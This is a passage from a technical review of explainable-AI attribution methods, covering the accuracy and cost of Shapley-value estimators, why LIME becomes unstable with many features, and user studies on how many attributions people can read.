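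| Mask and its opposite | Outputs | Odd part for the first mask | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty; A, B, C | 0; 10 | −5 | 5 |
| A; B, C | 4; 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B; A, C | 2; 4 | −1 | 3 |
| C; A, B | 0; 10 | −5 | 5 |

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, because an even function gives every unit a Shapley value of zero. If unit i joins the set S in one order of arrival, then in the reversed order it joins all the units that originally came after it. When v is even, the effect of i in the reversed order is minus its effect in the original one. Every order has a reverse, so these effects cancel.

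In the example, the odd part is exactly −5 + 6A + 4B. The interaction term between A and B is now in the even part, and the coefficients of A and B in the odd part are their Shapley values. One pair of masks is enough to find A's value. The output for A alone is 2 higher than the output for B and C together, so A's Shapley value minus those of B and C is 2. The three values add up to 10, so A's is 6.

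Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing splits the regression into two separate problems, one for each part. The even part then doesn't affect the attributions, whereas with unpaired masks it adds noise to them. They also cite a 2025 proof by Mayer and Wüthrich that paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values whenever no interaction involves more than two units. For such a model with 100 units, 99 suitable pairs and the two end points are enough, which makes 200 masks instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

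Interactions among three or more units contribute to the odd part, so some error remains for most models. Pairing also means that m masks provide only m/2 independent observations. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore note that pairing is not guaranteed to help, although unpaired sampling did worse on every data set they tested.

### What the n log n guarantee covers

Musco and Witter's estimator, Leverage SHAP, keeps the KernelSHAP regression but changes how masks are sampled. It picks a size between 1 and n − 1, each with equal probability, and then a random mask of that size. This scheme follows from leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much a single observation can influence a fit. KernelSHAP in its basic form draws masks in proportion to their regression weights, which favours masks that keep very few or nearly all of the units. With ten units, 39% of its draws keep one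 or nine units, compared with 22% for Leverage SHAP.

Leverage SHAP comes with a proof of how many masks it needs. The number is of the order of

n × log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and ε is the accepted loss of fit. If δ and ε stay fixed, the first term grows fastest, so the requirement is of order n log n. This is close to the best possible for sampling methods that fit a linear formula to n variables, since in the worst case any such method needs a number of samples proportional to n. For the photograph, n log n is about 540,000. With δ and ε both at 0.1, the other term is 100n, or 5 million, before any constant factors. Cutting the probability of failure from 10% to 1% makes that term ten times larger.

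The guarantee concerns the regression objective. With probability 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the estimated formula, taken over all masks, is at most 1 + ε times that of the exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter derive from this a bound on the attributions themselves:

Σ (estimate of φᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε × γ × Σ φᵢ²

Here γ measures how poorly the exact Shapley values fit the model. It is zero for a model that adds up its units' effects, about 0.43 for the three-unit example, and larger for models with strong interactions. In the experiments, every regression-based estimator became less accurate as γ rose.

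This bounds the total squared error, and so the average, but not the error of each attribution. Suppose that 1,000 units each have an attribution of about 1 and that εγ is 0.01. The bound then allows a total squared error of 10, so every attribution could be off by 0.1, or one could be off by about 3 with the rest nearly perfect. The bound also doesn't guarantee the ranking, because two units whose attributions differ by 0.05 can easily change places. It is therefore consistent with the previous section's hardness results for rankings and percentage errors.

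KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper. They report that Chen and colleagues (2025) have since proved one in a framework that covers both estimators.

Musco and Witter also measured the error in tree models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. They divided the total squared error by the total squared attribution so that results could be compared between data sets. On Communities, a data set of crime statistics, ten masks per feature gave an average relative error of 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the SHAP library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square root of 0.014 is about 0.12, so even with Leverage SHAP the typical error was about 12% of a typical attribution. An error of that size is small enough to identify a dominant feature but too large to rank many weak ones.

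With this many units, solving the regression can take longer than the model calls. For m masks and n units, it takes on the order of m × n² operations. For the photograph and 102,400 masks, about two per pixel, this is 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would take more than four minutes on a processor that carries out a trillion per second. The model calls would take under two minutes at a millisecond each. Musco and Witter note that iterative solvers can reduce the regression time.

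### Estimators that include interactions

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP fit a formula with one term per unit, so interactions the formula can't represent add to the sampling error. Several newer estimators fit a richer formula and then compute that formula's Shapley values exactly.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of units to the regression. In the three-unit example, it could fit the model without error and then divide the coefficient of AB equally between A and B. But 101 units have 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triples, and the regression time grows with the square of the number of terms. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that, with paired masks, adding all the pairs leaves the attributions unchanged, so a complete set of interactions can improve them only if it also includes the triples.

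RegressionMSR, a 2025 method by Witter and colleagues, avoids listing the terms by fitting boosted decision trees to the sampled masks and their outputs. An exact tree algorithm then computes the trees' Shapley values. The trees only approximate the model, so the method also estimates a correction from the differences between their outputs and the model's. Because Shapley values are additive, adding this correction to the trees' values gives an estimate for the model. That estimate approaches the true values as the number of masks grows, whereas the trees' values alone can stay wrong however many masks are used.

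OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, combines several of these ideas:

1. Sample masks in opposite pairs and run the model on them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results and use an existing method, ProxySPEX, to find the strongest interactions in the trees.
3. Keep only interactions among an odd number of units, since the others do not affect the Shapley values.
4. Fit a regression with one term per unit plus the selected interactions, and compute the Shapley values from its coefficients.

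By default, the method allows one term for every ten masks. With 10,000 masks, this setting made its squared error at least 6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on every data set in that comparison, and 62 times lower on one. Including too many interactions reversed the gains because the regression began to overfit the sample.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on eight problems with 14 to 101 units, using about 100 masks per unit and 30 predictions per problem. The table gives the mean squared error for three of the problems. One is an image classifier with each picture divided into 16 patches, and the other two are tree models, one for a health survey (NHANES) and one for crime data.

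| Estimator | Image, 16 units | NHANES, 79 units | Crime, 101 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000010 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

On the Crime data, OddSHAP's error is about a twentieth of permutation sampling's and less than a quarter of RegressionMSR's. Errors can be compared only within a column, because squared error grows with the scale of a model's output, and that scale differs between models. The increase from left to right therefore doesn't measure the effect of adding units.

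Counting masks also understates the number of model calls. For the tree models, the researchers filled in removed columns with values from 50 background rows, so each mask took 50 calls. One explanation on the Crime data used 11,126 masks and therefore more than half a million calls.

The benchmark doesn't test estimates where they matter most, on neural networks with too many units to run every mask. Its two neural networks had 14 and 16 units, few enough to run every mask and get the exact answer. All the problems with more units used tree models, which have an exact algorithm and don't need an estimate. The results for trees may not carry over to networks. One estimator in the benchmark ignores all interactions among five or more units. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on a tree model with 30 features, but 35 times OddSHAP's on a text classifier with 14 tokens. Fumagalli and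 colleagues confirmed that these interactions are negligible in the tree models and substantial in the networks.

The benchmark also falls far short of the scale of pixels. A hundred masks for each of 50,176 pixels would total about 5 million, and OddSHAP would then fit about 500,000 terms by default. Its regression would take around 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about a week at a trillion per second. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for large budgets, which would shorten the regression, but they tested at most 20,000 masks.

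### The same prediction explained twice

Users rarely know the exact Shapley values, so they can't measure the estimation error directly, but they can run the program again and compare the results. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used KernelSHAP to explain each model's predictions five times. Each run drew a new set of 100 background rows to fill in removed features and used at most 1,024 masks. One model gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run listed the amount of credit, existing loans and the loan's duration as the three main reasons, while another listed savings, the status of the checking account and credit history.

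Variation did not always increase with the number of features. Every row in the table below uses the same type of neural network, and a "change" means that the most important feature differed between two runs.

| Data set | Features | Changes in the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 6% of run pairs |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 43% |
| German Credit | 16 | 4% |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 36% |

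With ten features, 1,024 masks cover every possible combination, so a shortage of masks can't explain the 43%. The variation comes from the background rows, because a new set of rows changes the value function and therefore the quantity that KernelSHAP estimates. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed in 49% of run pairs with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600, which took 16 times as many model calls.

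The Arrhythmia data are more relevant to this report because they have hundreds of features. KernelSHAP used fewer than four masks per feature, and the software limited each explanation to ten features with non-zero attributions. On average, two runs on the same patient shared only about five of the ten. The top three features differed in 78 to 84% of run pairs, depending on the type of network and how the background rows were chosen. KernelSHAP can therefore be very unstable with hundreds of features and an ordinary number of masks. How much of the instability comes from the number of features is unclear, because the data differ from the other datasets in many ways and both the masks and the background rows changed between runs.

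On the four smaller data sets, the attributions usually changed little between runs. With 100 background rows, the total distance between two runs' explanations almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues set for notable disagreement. The rankings changed because many features had similar attributions, so a small shift could reorder them. A low average error of the kind that Musco and Witter guarantee is therefore not enough for someone who reads only the top three features.

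Some users replace the background rows with a few typical rows computed by a clustering algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the differences between runs. The more repeatable output can be misleading, however, because the clustered rows define a different value function, which the program then estimates consistently. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons with clustered rows, against 6% with randomly drawn rows.

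### Attributions in a single pass

All the estimators so far start over for each input. A company that needs to explain a million predictions can instead train a second network, an explainer, that takes an input and returns all its attributions at once. FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) trains its explainer to minimise the KernelSHAP regression error across many inputs and masks, so it doesn't need exact Shapley values to train on. ViT-Shapley applies the same idea to vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. ShapTST, a 2025 method for time series, trains one network to output both the prediction and its attributions.

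A trained explainer moves the model calls from explanation time to training. Each explanation then takes about the same amount of computation, however many masks a sampling method would have needed. This saves computation when there are many similar inputs to explain, but not when there is only one. A user who doubts a KernelSHAP result can make it more accurate by sampling more masks, but a trained explainer gives the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. Checking that answer on a new input requires the sampling that the explainer was supposed to replace.

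*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) removes the calls to the model altogether. Its network takes only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them, and it infers attributions from patterns it learned on synthetic tables. On 11 real data sets with 4 to 10 features, the correlation between these attributions and the exact SHAP values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. The number of features was the best predictor of failure. On synthetic data with 50 features, the average correlation was 0.13, which is too low to be useful.

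This fall is evidence about explanation without access to the model. It doesn't show that trained explainers in general fail with many features, since FastSHAP and ViT-Shapley both have that access. Different models can make the same predictions for different reasons, so a method that never queries the model can't tell them apart. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and aim for the attributions that are most plausible given the data. Their comparison also included a related network that received ten correct explanations as examples, and its accuracy typically improved as the number of features rose to 20.

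Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside KernelSHAP, uses the structure of the neural network instead of a sample of masks or a second network. A neural network consists of many simple operations whose Shapley values are easy to compute. For each operation, Deep SHAP divides an input's attribution by the difference between the input's value and its baseline to get a multiplier, the change in output per unit of change in input. It then works backwards from the output and multiplies the multipliers along each path, much as training algorithms compute gradients. With one baseline, a forward and a backward pass give attributions for all 50,176 pixels.

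Combining the multipliers in this way is exact for a linear network, but real networks are not linear, so the method itself introduces an error. Suppose a network computes 2x + y − 2 and replaces any negative result with 0. The input is x = 1 and y = 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. The full input gives an output of 1, and removing either variable or both gives 0. Both variables are equally necessary, so their Shapley values are ½ each.

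Deep SHAP gives a different answer. The weighted sum rises from −2 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier of the last step is ⅓. Multiplying it by the coefficients 2 and 1 gives ⅔ for x and ⅓ for y. The total is correct and the result is the same on every run, but the split between x and y is wrong. More computing time would not correct it, because Deep SHAP has no sample to enlarge.

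## Why can LIME become unstable when there are many units?

LIME also runs the model on random masks, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions. More masks should bring the runs closer together, but in some settings they hardly help. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) used LIME to explain an image classifier's prediction for one photograph twice, with different random seeds and 16,384 masks each time. The Jaccard index of the two explanations was below 0.4.

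The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items across both. The lists A, B, C and B, C, D share two of four items, so their index is 0.5. In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues compared the 20 image patches with the largest attributions, so an index below 0.4 means that two lists share at most 11 patches. Two random choices of 20 patches out of 50 would share about 8 and have an index of about 0.25.

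Besides sampling masks, LIME weights them by their distance from the input, shrinks the coefficients and often keeps only a few units. Each of these steps can add to the instability when n, the number of units, is large.

### Weights close to zero

As Tan and colleagues describe it, LIME keeps or removes each unit with equal probability. Most masks therefore keep about half of the units, and masks close to the full input become very rare as the number of units grows. The chance that a mask keeps at least 90% of the units is about 1 in 100 with 10 units, 1 in 5,000 with 20 and 2 in a billion with 50. The 2016 version of LIME first draws the number of units to keep, which produces more masks that keep nearly everything.

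LIME uses proximity weights, exp(−distance²/σ²), to compensate for this. Tan and colleagues use Euclidean distance, so the squared distance is the number of removed units. They set σ, the kernel width, to 0.25, the default for images. Each removed unit multiplies the weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. With 20 units, a sample with half of them removed has a weight of e⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰.

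Such weights matter because the LIME library fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ weight × (model output − surrogate output)² + λ × Σ coefficient²

The second term is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and λ is 1 by default. The sample weights shrink the first term but not the penalty. Suppose the sample contains the original image and one copy that lacks a single patch, and that removing this patch lowers the output by 10. The copy has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, so the patch's coefficient w minimises e⁻¹⁶ × (10 − w)² + w². The solution is about 0.000001 instead of 10. Even this case is unlikely, since 1,000 random masks of 20 units have only a 2% chance of including one that removes at most one unit.

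The software can still rank these tiny coefficients, but the ranking depends largely on chance. Among 1,000 masks of 20 units, the one closest to the input typically removes three units and has nine million times the weight of a mask that removes four. The top-ranked units will therefore mostly be the ones that this mask removed, and they would be different with another seed.

Tan and colleagues tested this account on 100 ImageNet pictures with ten seeds each. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME became more stable when they gave all masks equal weight, and slightly more stable when they dropped the penalty. With the usual weights and penalty, R² was close to zero at these widths, so the surrogate returned nearly the same output for every mask.

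### Does the LIME library work this way?

The calculation depends on Euclidean distance, which the 2016 paper recommended for images, but the LIME library uses cosine distance for images by default, according to its documentation. The cosine distance between the full input and a mask that keeps a share s of the units is 1 − √s. For a half-masked image this is 0.29, whether the image has 20 patches or 2,000. With a width of 0.25, the weight is then about 0.25 rather than 10⁻⁷⁰. The formula that *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives for the library's version for tables halves the exponent, which would raise the weight to about 0.5.

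For tables, the library uses Euclidean distance, but its default kernel width is 0.75√n, which grows with the number of columns, n. The sample weights therefore stay well above zero. Garreau and von Luxburg find that with 5,000 samples and reasonable widths, the default penalty makes virtually no difference to the coefficients. In their experiment, the penalty had a noticeable effect only when its strength, λ, was around 1,000.

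One of Tan and colleagues' results also fits their formula poorly. With 40 patches and a width of 1, a half-masked image should have a weight of e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so the penalty should still dominate. Yet at this width, removing the weights or the penalty made little difference. Their code builds on the official library, so the experiments may have used a distance other than the one in the formula. In that case, the instability they measured would still be real, but vanishing weights might not be its cause.

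Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023) ran a cleaner test in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*. They explained a random forest's predictions on breast-cancer data with 30 columns, changing only the distance metric and the kernel width. Their Coefficients Stability Index compares each coefficient's 95% confidence intervals across repeated runs, and is 100 if the intervals always overlap.

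| Distance | Kernel width | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.75√n | 99.4 |
| Manhattan | 0.75√n | 9.5 |
| Manhattan | 0.75n | 99.4 |

Manhattan distance counts the changed columns without taking a square root. A typical sample changes 22 or 23 of the 30 columns, which gives it a weight of about e⁻³⁰ in the middle row. So vanishing weights can make LIME unstable with as few as 30 units, but a suitable width prevents this. Users of other software have to check the width themselves. DEEL-AI publishes another implementation of LIME, which uses Euclidean distance and a fixed default width. Its documentation warns that the width must change with the size of the input, or all the weights may be close to zero.

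### Distances that are nearly equal

A width that grows with n keeps the weights from vanishing, but it doesn't make the explanation local. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) note in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that in spaces with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest points from a given point are almost equally far away. LIME computes its weights before it selects any columns, so all the columns count towards the distance.

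The effect is easy to calculate for tables with the library's default quartiles. A sampled value falls into the same quartile as the original about a quarter of the time. A typical sample therefore changes three quarters of the units. As n grows, the samples differ less and less from this average:

| Columns | Changed columns in at least about 95% of samples | Weights of these samples |
|---|---|---|
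| 10 | 5 to 10 | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| 100 | 67 to 83 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 723 to 777 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

With 1,000 columns, the weighted fit is practically the same as an unweighted one. Garreau and von Luxburg derive what LIME then computes. With four bins per column and many samples, the coefficient of column j approaches

4/3 × (average output when column j is in the input's quartile − average output over all samples)

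In both averages, the other columns vary over the whole range of the data. So a 70-year-old patient's coefficient for age describes the effect of being in the oldest quartile for patients in general. Another patient in the same quartile would get the same coefficient.

Tan and colleagues found that equal weights can make LIME more stable. But LIME can still be unstable if many coefficients are small and similar, because sampling noise can then reorder them. In an example from Visani and colleagues, a boosted-tree model for credit risk used 100 variables, and LIME gave many of them low attributions of nearly the same size. They blame the kernel for this and advise users to reduce the number of variables before training the model. But the example doesn't rule out that the model relied on many variables to a similar extent.

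Finer units also weaken the signal in images. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) analyses a simple detector that responds only if a certain shape is fully visible. If the shape covers p patches and the kernel is wide, each of these patches gets an attribution of about 1/2^(p−1), and all other patches get zero. That is 0.5 with two patches, 0.06 with five and 0.002 with ten. The attributions shrink because a patch matters only when all the other patches of the shape are present. With ten patches, only one random mask in 512 keeps the other nine.

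With p patches, the Shapley value of each patch would be 1/p, or 0.1 for ten patches. LIME's value is much smaller and hard to estimate, because only one mask in 1,024 shows the complete shape. The library draws 1,000 masks for an image by default, so one run may include no such mask and the next may include two. Dividing the picture into smaller patches can therefore make LIME unstable even if all the weights are reasonable.

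### Choosing among similar units

Many users ask LIME for only a few units, which adds another source of instability. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on the breast-cancer data and explained one prediction 100 times. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five of the 30 columns with Lasso. Only three columns appeared in every explanation, and their order changed between runs.

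Lasso builds its list one step at a time, starting with the unit most strongly correlated with the model's output. It raises that unit's coefficient until another unit is equally correlated with the part of the output still unexplained, then adds the new unit and continues. If two candidates are almost tied, a small change in the sample can reverse the choice. This also changes the unexplained part, which affects which units are added next.

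As the number of units grows, it becomes more likely that a unit with no effect will look important by chance. With 1,000 samples, such a unit typically shows a correlation of about 0.03 with the output. The largest chance correlation is usually around 0.06 among 10 of these units and around 0.1 among 600. A unit with no effect can therefore easily displace one with a weak but real effect from the explanation.

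Correlated columns indirectly make near ties more likely. Garreau and von Luxburg note that LIME samples each column independently, so any correlation in the training data disappears from the samples. But a model trained on a tumour's radius, perimeter and area may rely partly on each, since they carry much the same information. LIME then has to select from several columns with similar, moderate effects.

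Zhou and colleagues also explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which makes 600 units. The table gives the average Jaccard index for LIME over 20 runs, by the number of top units compared:

| Top units compared | Breast cancer, 30 units | Sepsis, first patient, 600 units | Sepsis, second patient, 600 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
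| 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

For the sepsis patients, two lists of five units typically shared only one or two. All runs used 1,000 samples, fewer than two per unit in the sepsis data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the number of units and the complexity of the network may both contribute to the instability, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

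These experiments used Lasso. The LIME library's default selection method does not use Lasso, but near ties still occur with it. Zhou and colleagues propose the same kind of remedy for step-by-step selection in general.

### More samples, or better ones

Drawing more samples can make LIME more stable. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients for tabular data converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. But with ten columns split into quartiles, the default kernel width and a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, their theorem requires more than 10²⁰ samples to keep the total error below 0.1 with 95% probability. The library draws 5,000. The theorem covers the worst case, so a much smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't help users choose its size.

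S-LIME chooses the number of samples as it runs. Whenever Lasso is about to add a unit, the program tests whether the leading candidate would probably still lead with a new set of samples. If not, it estimates how many samples it needs and starts again. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the lead would reverse and the user accepts only 5%, it increases the number of samples from 1,000 to about 3,800. Halving the lead between two candidates quadruples the number of samples needed.

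This worked well in the sepsis example. With up to 100,000 samples, the Jaccard index was 1.0 for the top three units of both patients and at least 0.78 for the top five. But the program needs an upper limit on the number of samples, because no number is enough to separate two equally important units. The program also compares only the two leading candidates at each step. A stricter test against all 600 would require more samples, although Zhou and colleagues saw no loss of stability without it.

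Tan and colleagues' GLIME-Binomial draws masks in proportion to their LIME weights and then counts them equally, whereas LIME draws masks uniformly and gives most of them tiny weights. GLIME-Binomial keeps each unit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At a width of σ = 1, this is 73%, so a typical mask of 20 units keeps about 15. Without the penalty, the method approaches the same coefficients as LIME, but it avoids running the model on samples that would barely affect the fit.

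In the GLIME experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 masks at a width of 0.25, while LIME's Jaccard index was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 masks. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which at that width removes a unit about once in nine million draws. Four hundred masks of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all be copies of the full image, and a program could return the same list every time because it had no information about any patch's effect. This is another sign that the experiments used a different distance or scale.

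Tan and colleagues also prove that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME, but the proof compares sample sizes that are sufficient for each method, not the sizes each one needs. At a width of 0.25, even the sufficient sample size for GLIME-Binomial includes a factor of e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Sampling directly from the weighted distribution is a sound idea, but it still requires a sensible width.

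### Choosing the kernel width

The width affects the content of an explanation as well as its stability. Garreau and von Luxburg show that at certain widths, a column's coefficient can be zero even though the model uses that column. According to the documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) examined the effect of kernel width on a small data set with a single variable. A wider kernel made the coefficients more stable but lowered R², because a straight line can't follow a curved function over a long distance. In their method, the user therefore sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. They also argue against the ridge penalty because it helps with noisy data, and LIME's data contain no noise,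 since the outputs come directly from the model.

The search for the best width runs LIME many times. In the small example it took 60 runs, which would require 300,000 model calls if each run used 5,000 samples. Visani and colleagues also applied the method to a health survey with 79 columns, and the best width differed between the two people they examined. A single width for the whole data set may therefore suit some inputs better than others. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) also describes the width as especially hard to tune in high dimensions.

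A target for R² can also mislead when n is large. A linear surrogate with 79 units has 80 coefficients, including the intercept. If a narrow kernel leaves only 80 samples with non-negligible weight, the surrogate can usually match the model's output on all of them exactly, whatever the model does. R² on those samples is then 1, but the surrogate may poorly predict the model's output on new masks, so a user needs fresh masks to check its faithfulness.

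### Measuring stability

Even with these repairs, users still need to repeat a run and compare the results. Besides the index for coefficients, Visani and colleagues propose a Variables Stability Index, which is the average share of selected units that two runs have in common. Two lists of five units that share four score 80% on this index but 0.67 on the Jaccard index, so figures from papers that use different indices may not be comparable. The index for coefficients can be high even when every run is imprecise, because wide confidence intervals overlap easily.

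*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead uses the rank correlation between runs, which compares the ranks of all units. With hundreds of units, this correlation may be low only because the many unimportant units change rank, while the top five stay the same. The right measure depends on how much of the explanation people will read.

Repeated runs also show which differences between explanations are worth interpreting. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations before and after changing how a column is represented. It first measures how much LIME varies across random seeds, with 12 columns and 5,000 samples, and uses this variation as a noise floor. A difference between two patients' explanations deserves the same check, since a difference below the noise floor could come from the random masks alone.

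### Stable but unfaithful explanations

If the ridge penalty is large enough, every run returns coefficients close to zero, so the explanations are stable but the user learns nothing about the model from them. DLIME, a 2019 variant, replaces random sampling with groups of similar rows from the training data, so the same input always gets the same explanation. However, Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME may approximate the model poorly where there are few training rows. With many columns, most inputs have few close neighbours.

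Several recent variants replace LIME's linear surrogate to improve faithfulness. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a decision tree, which they convert into a small neural network and then adjust to the model's outputs. They report better fidelity than with the usual surrogates on several tabular data sets, but the method requires more computation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) proposes another non-linear surrogate, HF-LIME, and calls it stable because its error varies little from one input to the next. This consistency across inputs is useful, but it doesn't show that two runs on the same input agree.

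User ratings can't settle the question either. Tan and colleagues asked ten people how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding of the pictures. GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. But a model may be right for reasons no one would expect, and a faithful explanation would then get a low rating.

Amoukou and Brunel argue that LIME and Shapley values can both mislead even without sampling error. They consider a model that uses one pair of columns when a switch is off and a different pair when it is on. When the switch is off, the second pair doesn't affect the prediction, but both methods can still give its columns non-zero attributions because they also evaluate the model on inputs where the switch is on.

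The size of this effect on the Shapley value is easy to calculate. Suppose the switch is on in half of the data, and a column from the second pair would add 8 points if the switch were on. In half of all orders, the column arrives before the switch, while the method is still averaging over both switch positions, so it adds 4 points. In the other half it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, and every exact calculation will return that. This is correct for the chosen value function, but a user who wants to know which columns the model used for this input would wrongly conclude that it used this one.

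## How many attributions can a person read and use?

An exact and stable explanation is still of little use if nobody can read it. LIME addresses this problem by limiting each explanation to K units, but Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure how many units people can handle. They noted that the answer depends on the audience, since a machine-learning specialist may cope with a small network of linked variables while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features. They kept K constant in their examples, using ten patches to explain Google's Inception network, and left other values to future work.

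### What a top-ten list leaves out

How much of the effect a cap leaves out depends on how evenly the effect is spread across the units. Suppose an image classifier's output is 0.6 higher for a photograph than for the baseline, and each of the 50,176 pixels is a unit. If all pixels contribute equally, each attribution is about 0.000012, and a top-ten list accounts for only 0.00012 of the 0.6. The same list accounts for 0.54 if ten pixels contribute 0.054 each. The table also includes a case in between, where the second-largest attribution is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on.

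| How the pixels share the 0.6 | Share covered by the top ten | Pixels needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pixels contribute 0.054 each | 90% | 10 |
| Attributions fall in proportion to 1/rank | 26% | about 16,000 |
| All pixels contribute equally | 0.02% | 45,159 |

A prediction can still have a short explanation when the model has many features. For example, a prediction that relies on only six of 5,000 columns is easy to summarise. Pixel-by-pixel explanations are hard to shorten when the recognised object fills half of a photograph, because the prediction may depend on a large share of the pixels.

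A list of the largest attributions is harder to judge when attributions have opposite signs. Suppose the positive attributions add up to 2.6 and the negative ones to −2.0, for a net change of 0.6. The ten largest could all be positive and add up to 0.6, yet make up only 13% of the total absolute attribution, which is 4.6. A reader who compared the list's sum with the net change would wrongly think the list was complete.

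Software can show the reader how much a shortened list of attributions leaves out. For Shapley values, it can add one line with the combined attribution of all the other units, because the total is known. It can't do this for a capped LIME explanation, because the final fit drops the unselected units, so the reader has to look at R² instead. Suppose fifty patches each raise the output by 0.012, and LIME samples masks that keep or remove each patch independently and weights all masks equally. A surrogate limited to ten patches then has an R² of only 0.2.

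The cap also applies only to each single prediction, but many users want to understand how a model behaves in general. An auditor who reviews ten attributions for each of 200 loan decisions has to read 2,000 numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed a companion method, SP-LIME, which picks a small set of representative predictions whose explanations overlap as little as possible.

### Two features or eight

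The largest experiments on the number of features come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 laypeople for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and had help from a linear regression model. The model used all eight facts for some participants and only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for others. Only some participants saw the model's coefficients. In the first two experiments, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

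In those two experiments, participants first guessed what the model would predict for an apartment. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients made the smallest errors, probably because they could add $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. With eight coefficients, the same calculation takes eight multiplications and a longer sum.

Participants then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. They followed the predictions of the simple, visible model no more closely than those of the hidden eight-feature model, although on typical apartments their estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction instead of adjusting it.

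The group that saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors in guessing the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions and gave the least accurate price estimates. This is only tentative evidence of overload, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the pattern when they reanalyzed data from the first two experiments and had not registered it as a hypothesis beforehand. They also note that something particular to the eight-feature model may have put people off, such as its negative coefficient for the total number of rooms.

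Another result suggests that even two coefficients can distract people. The models badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and participants who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who did not. The difference appeared again in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, but it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. There was no such difference in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. The timing of an explanation and what draws people's attention may matter as much as the explanation's length.

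These results apply only indirectly to SHAP and LIME. A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom holds for every apartment, and the reader has to multiply it by the number of bathrooms. A SHAP attribution already includes that multiplication for the apartment in question, so the reader only has to add. Eight attributions may therefore be easier to use than eight coefficients for a single prediction, but the reader learns less from them about how the model would price the next apartment.

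### Longer explanations take more time

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how the length of an explanation affects the time people take to use it. They recruited 600 people online and gave them explanations consisting of invented rules about which food or medicine suits an alien. Participants had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the experiments on length, the explanation had two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the response time in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medical version. Accuracy fell slightly as the explanation grew.

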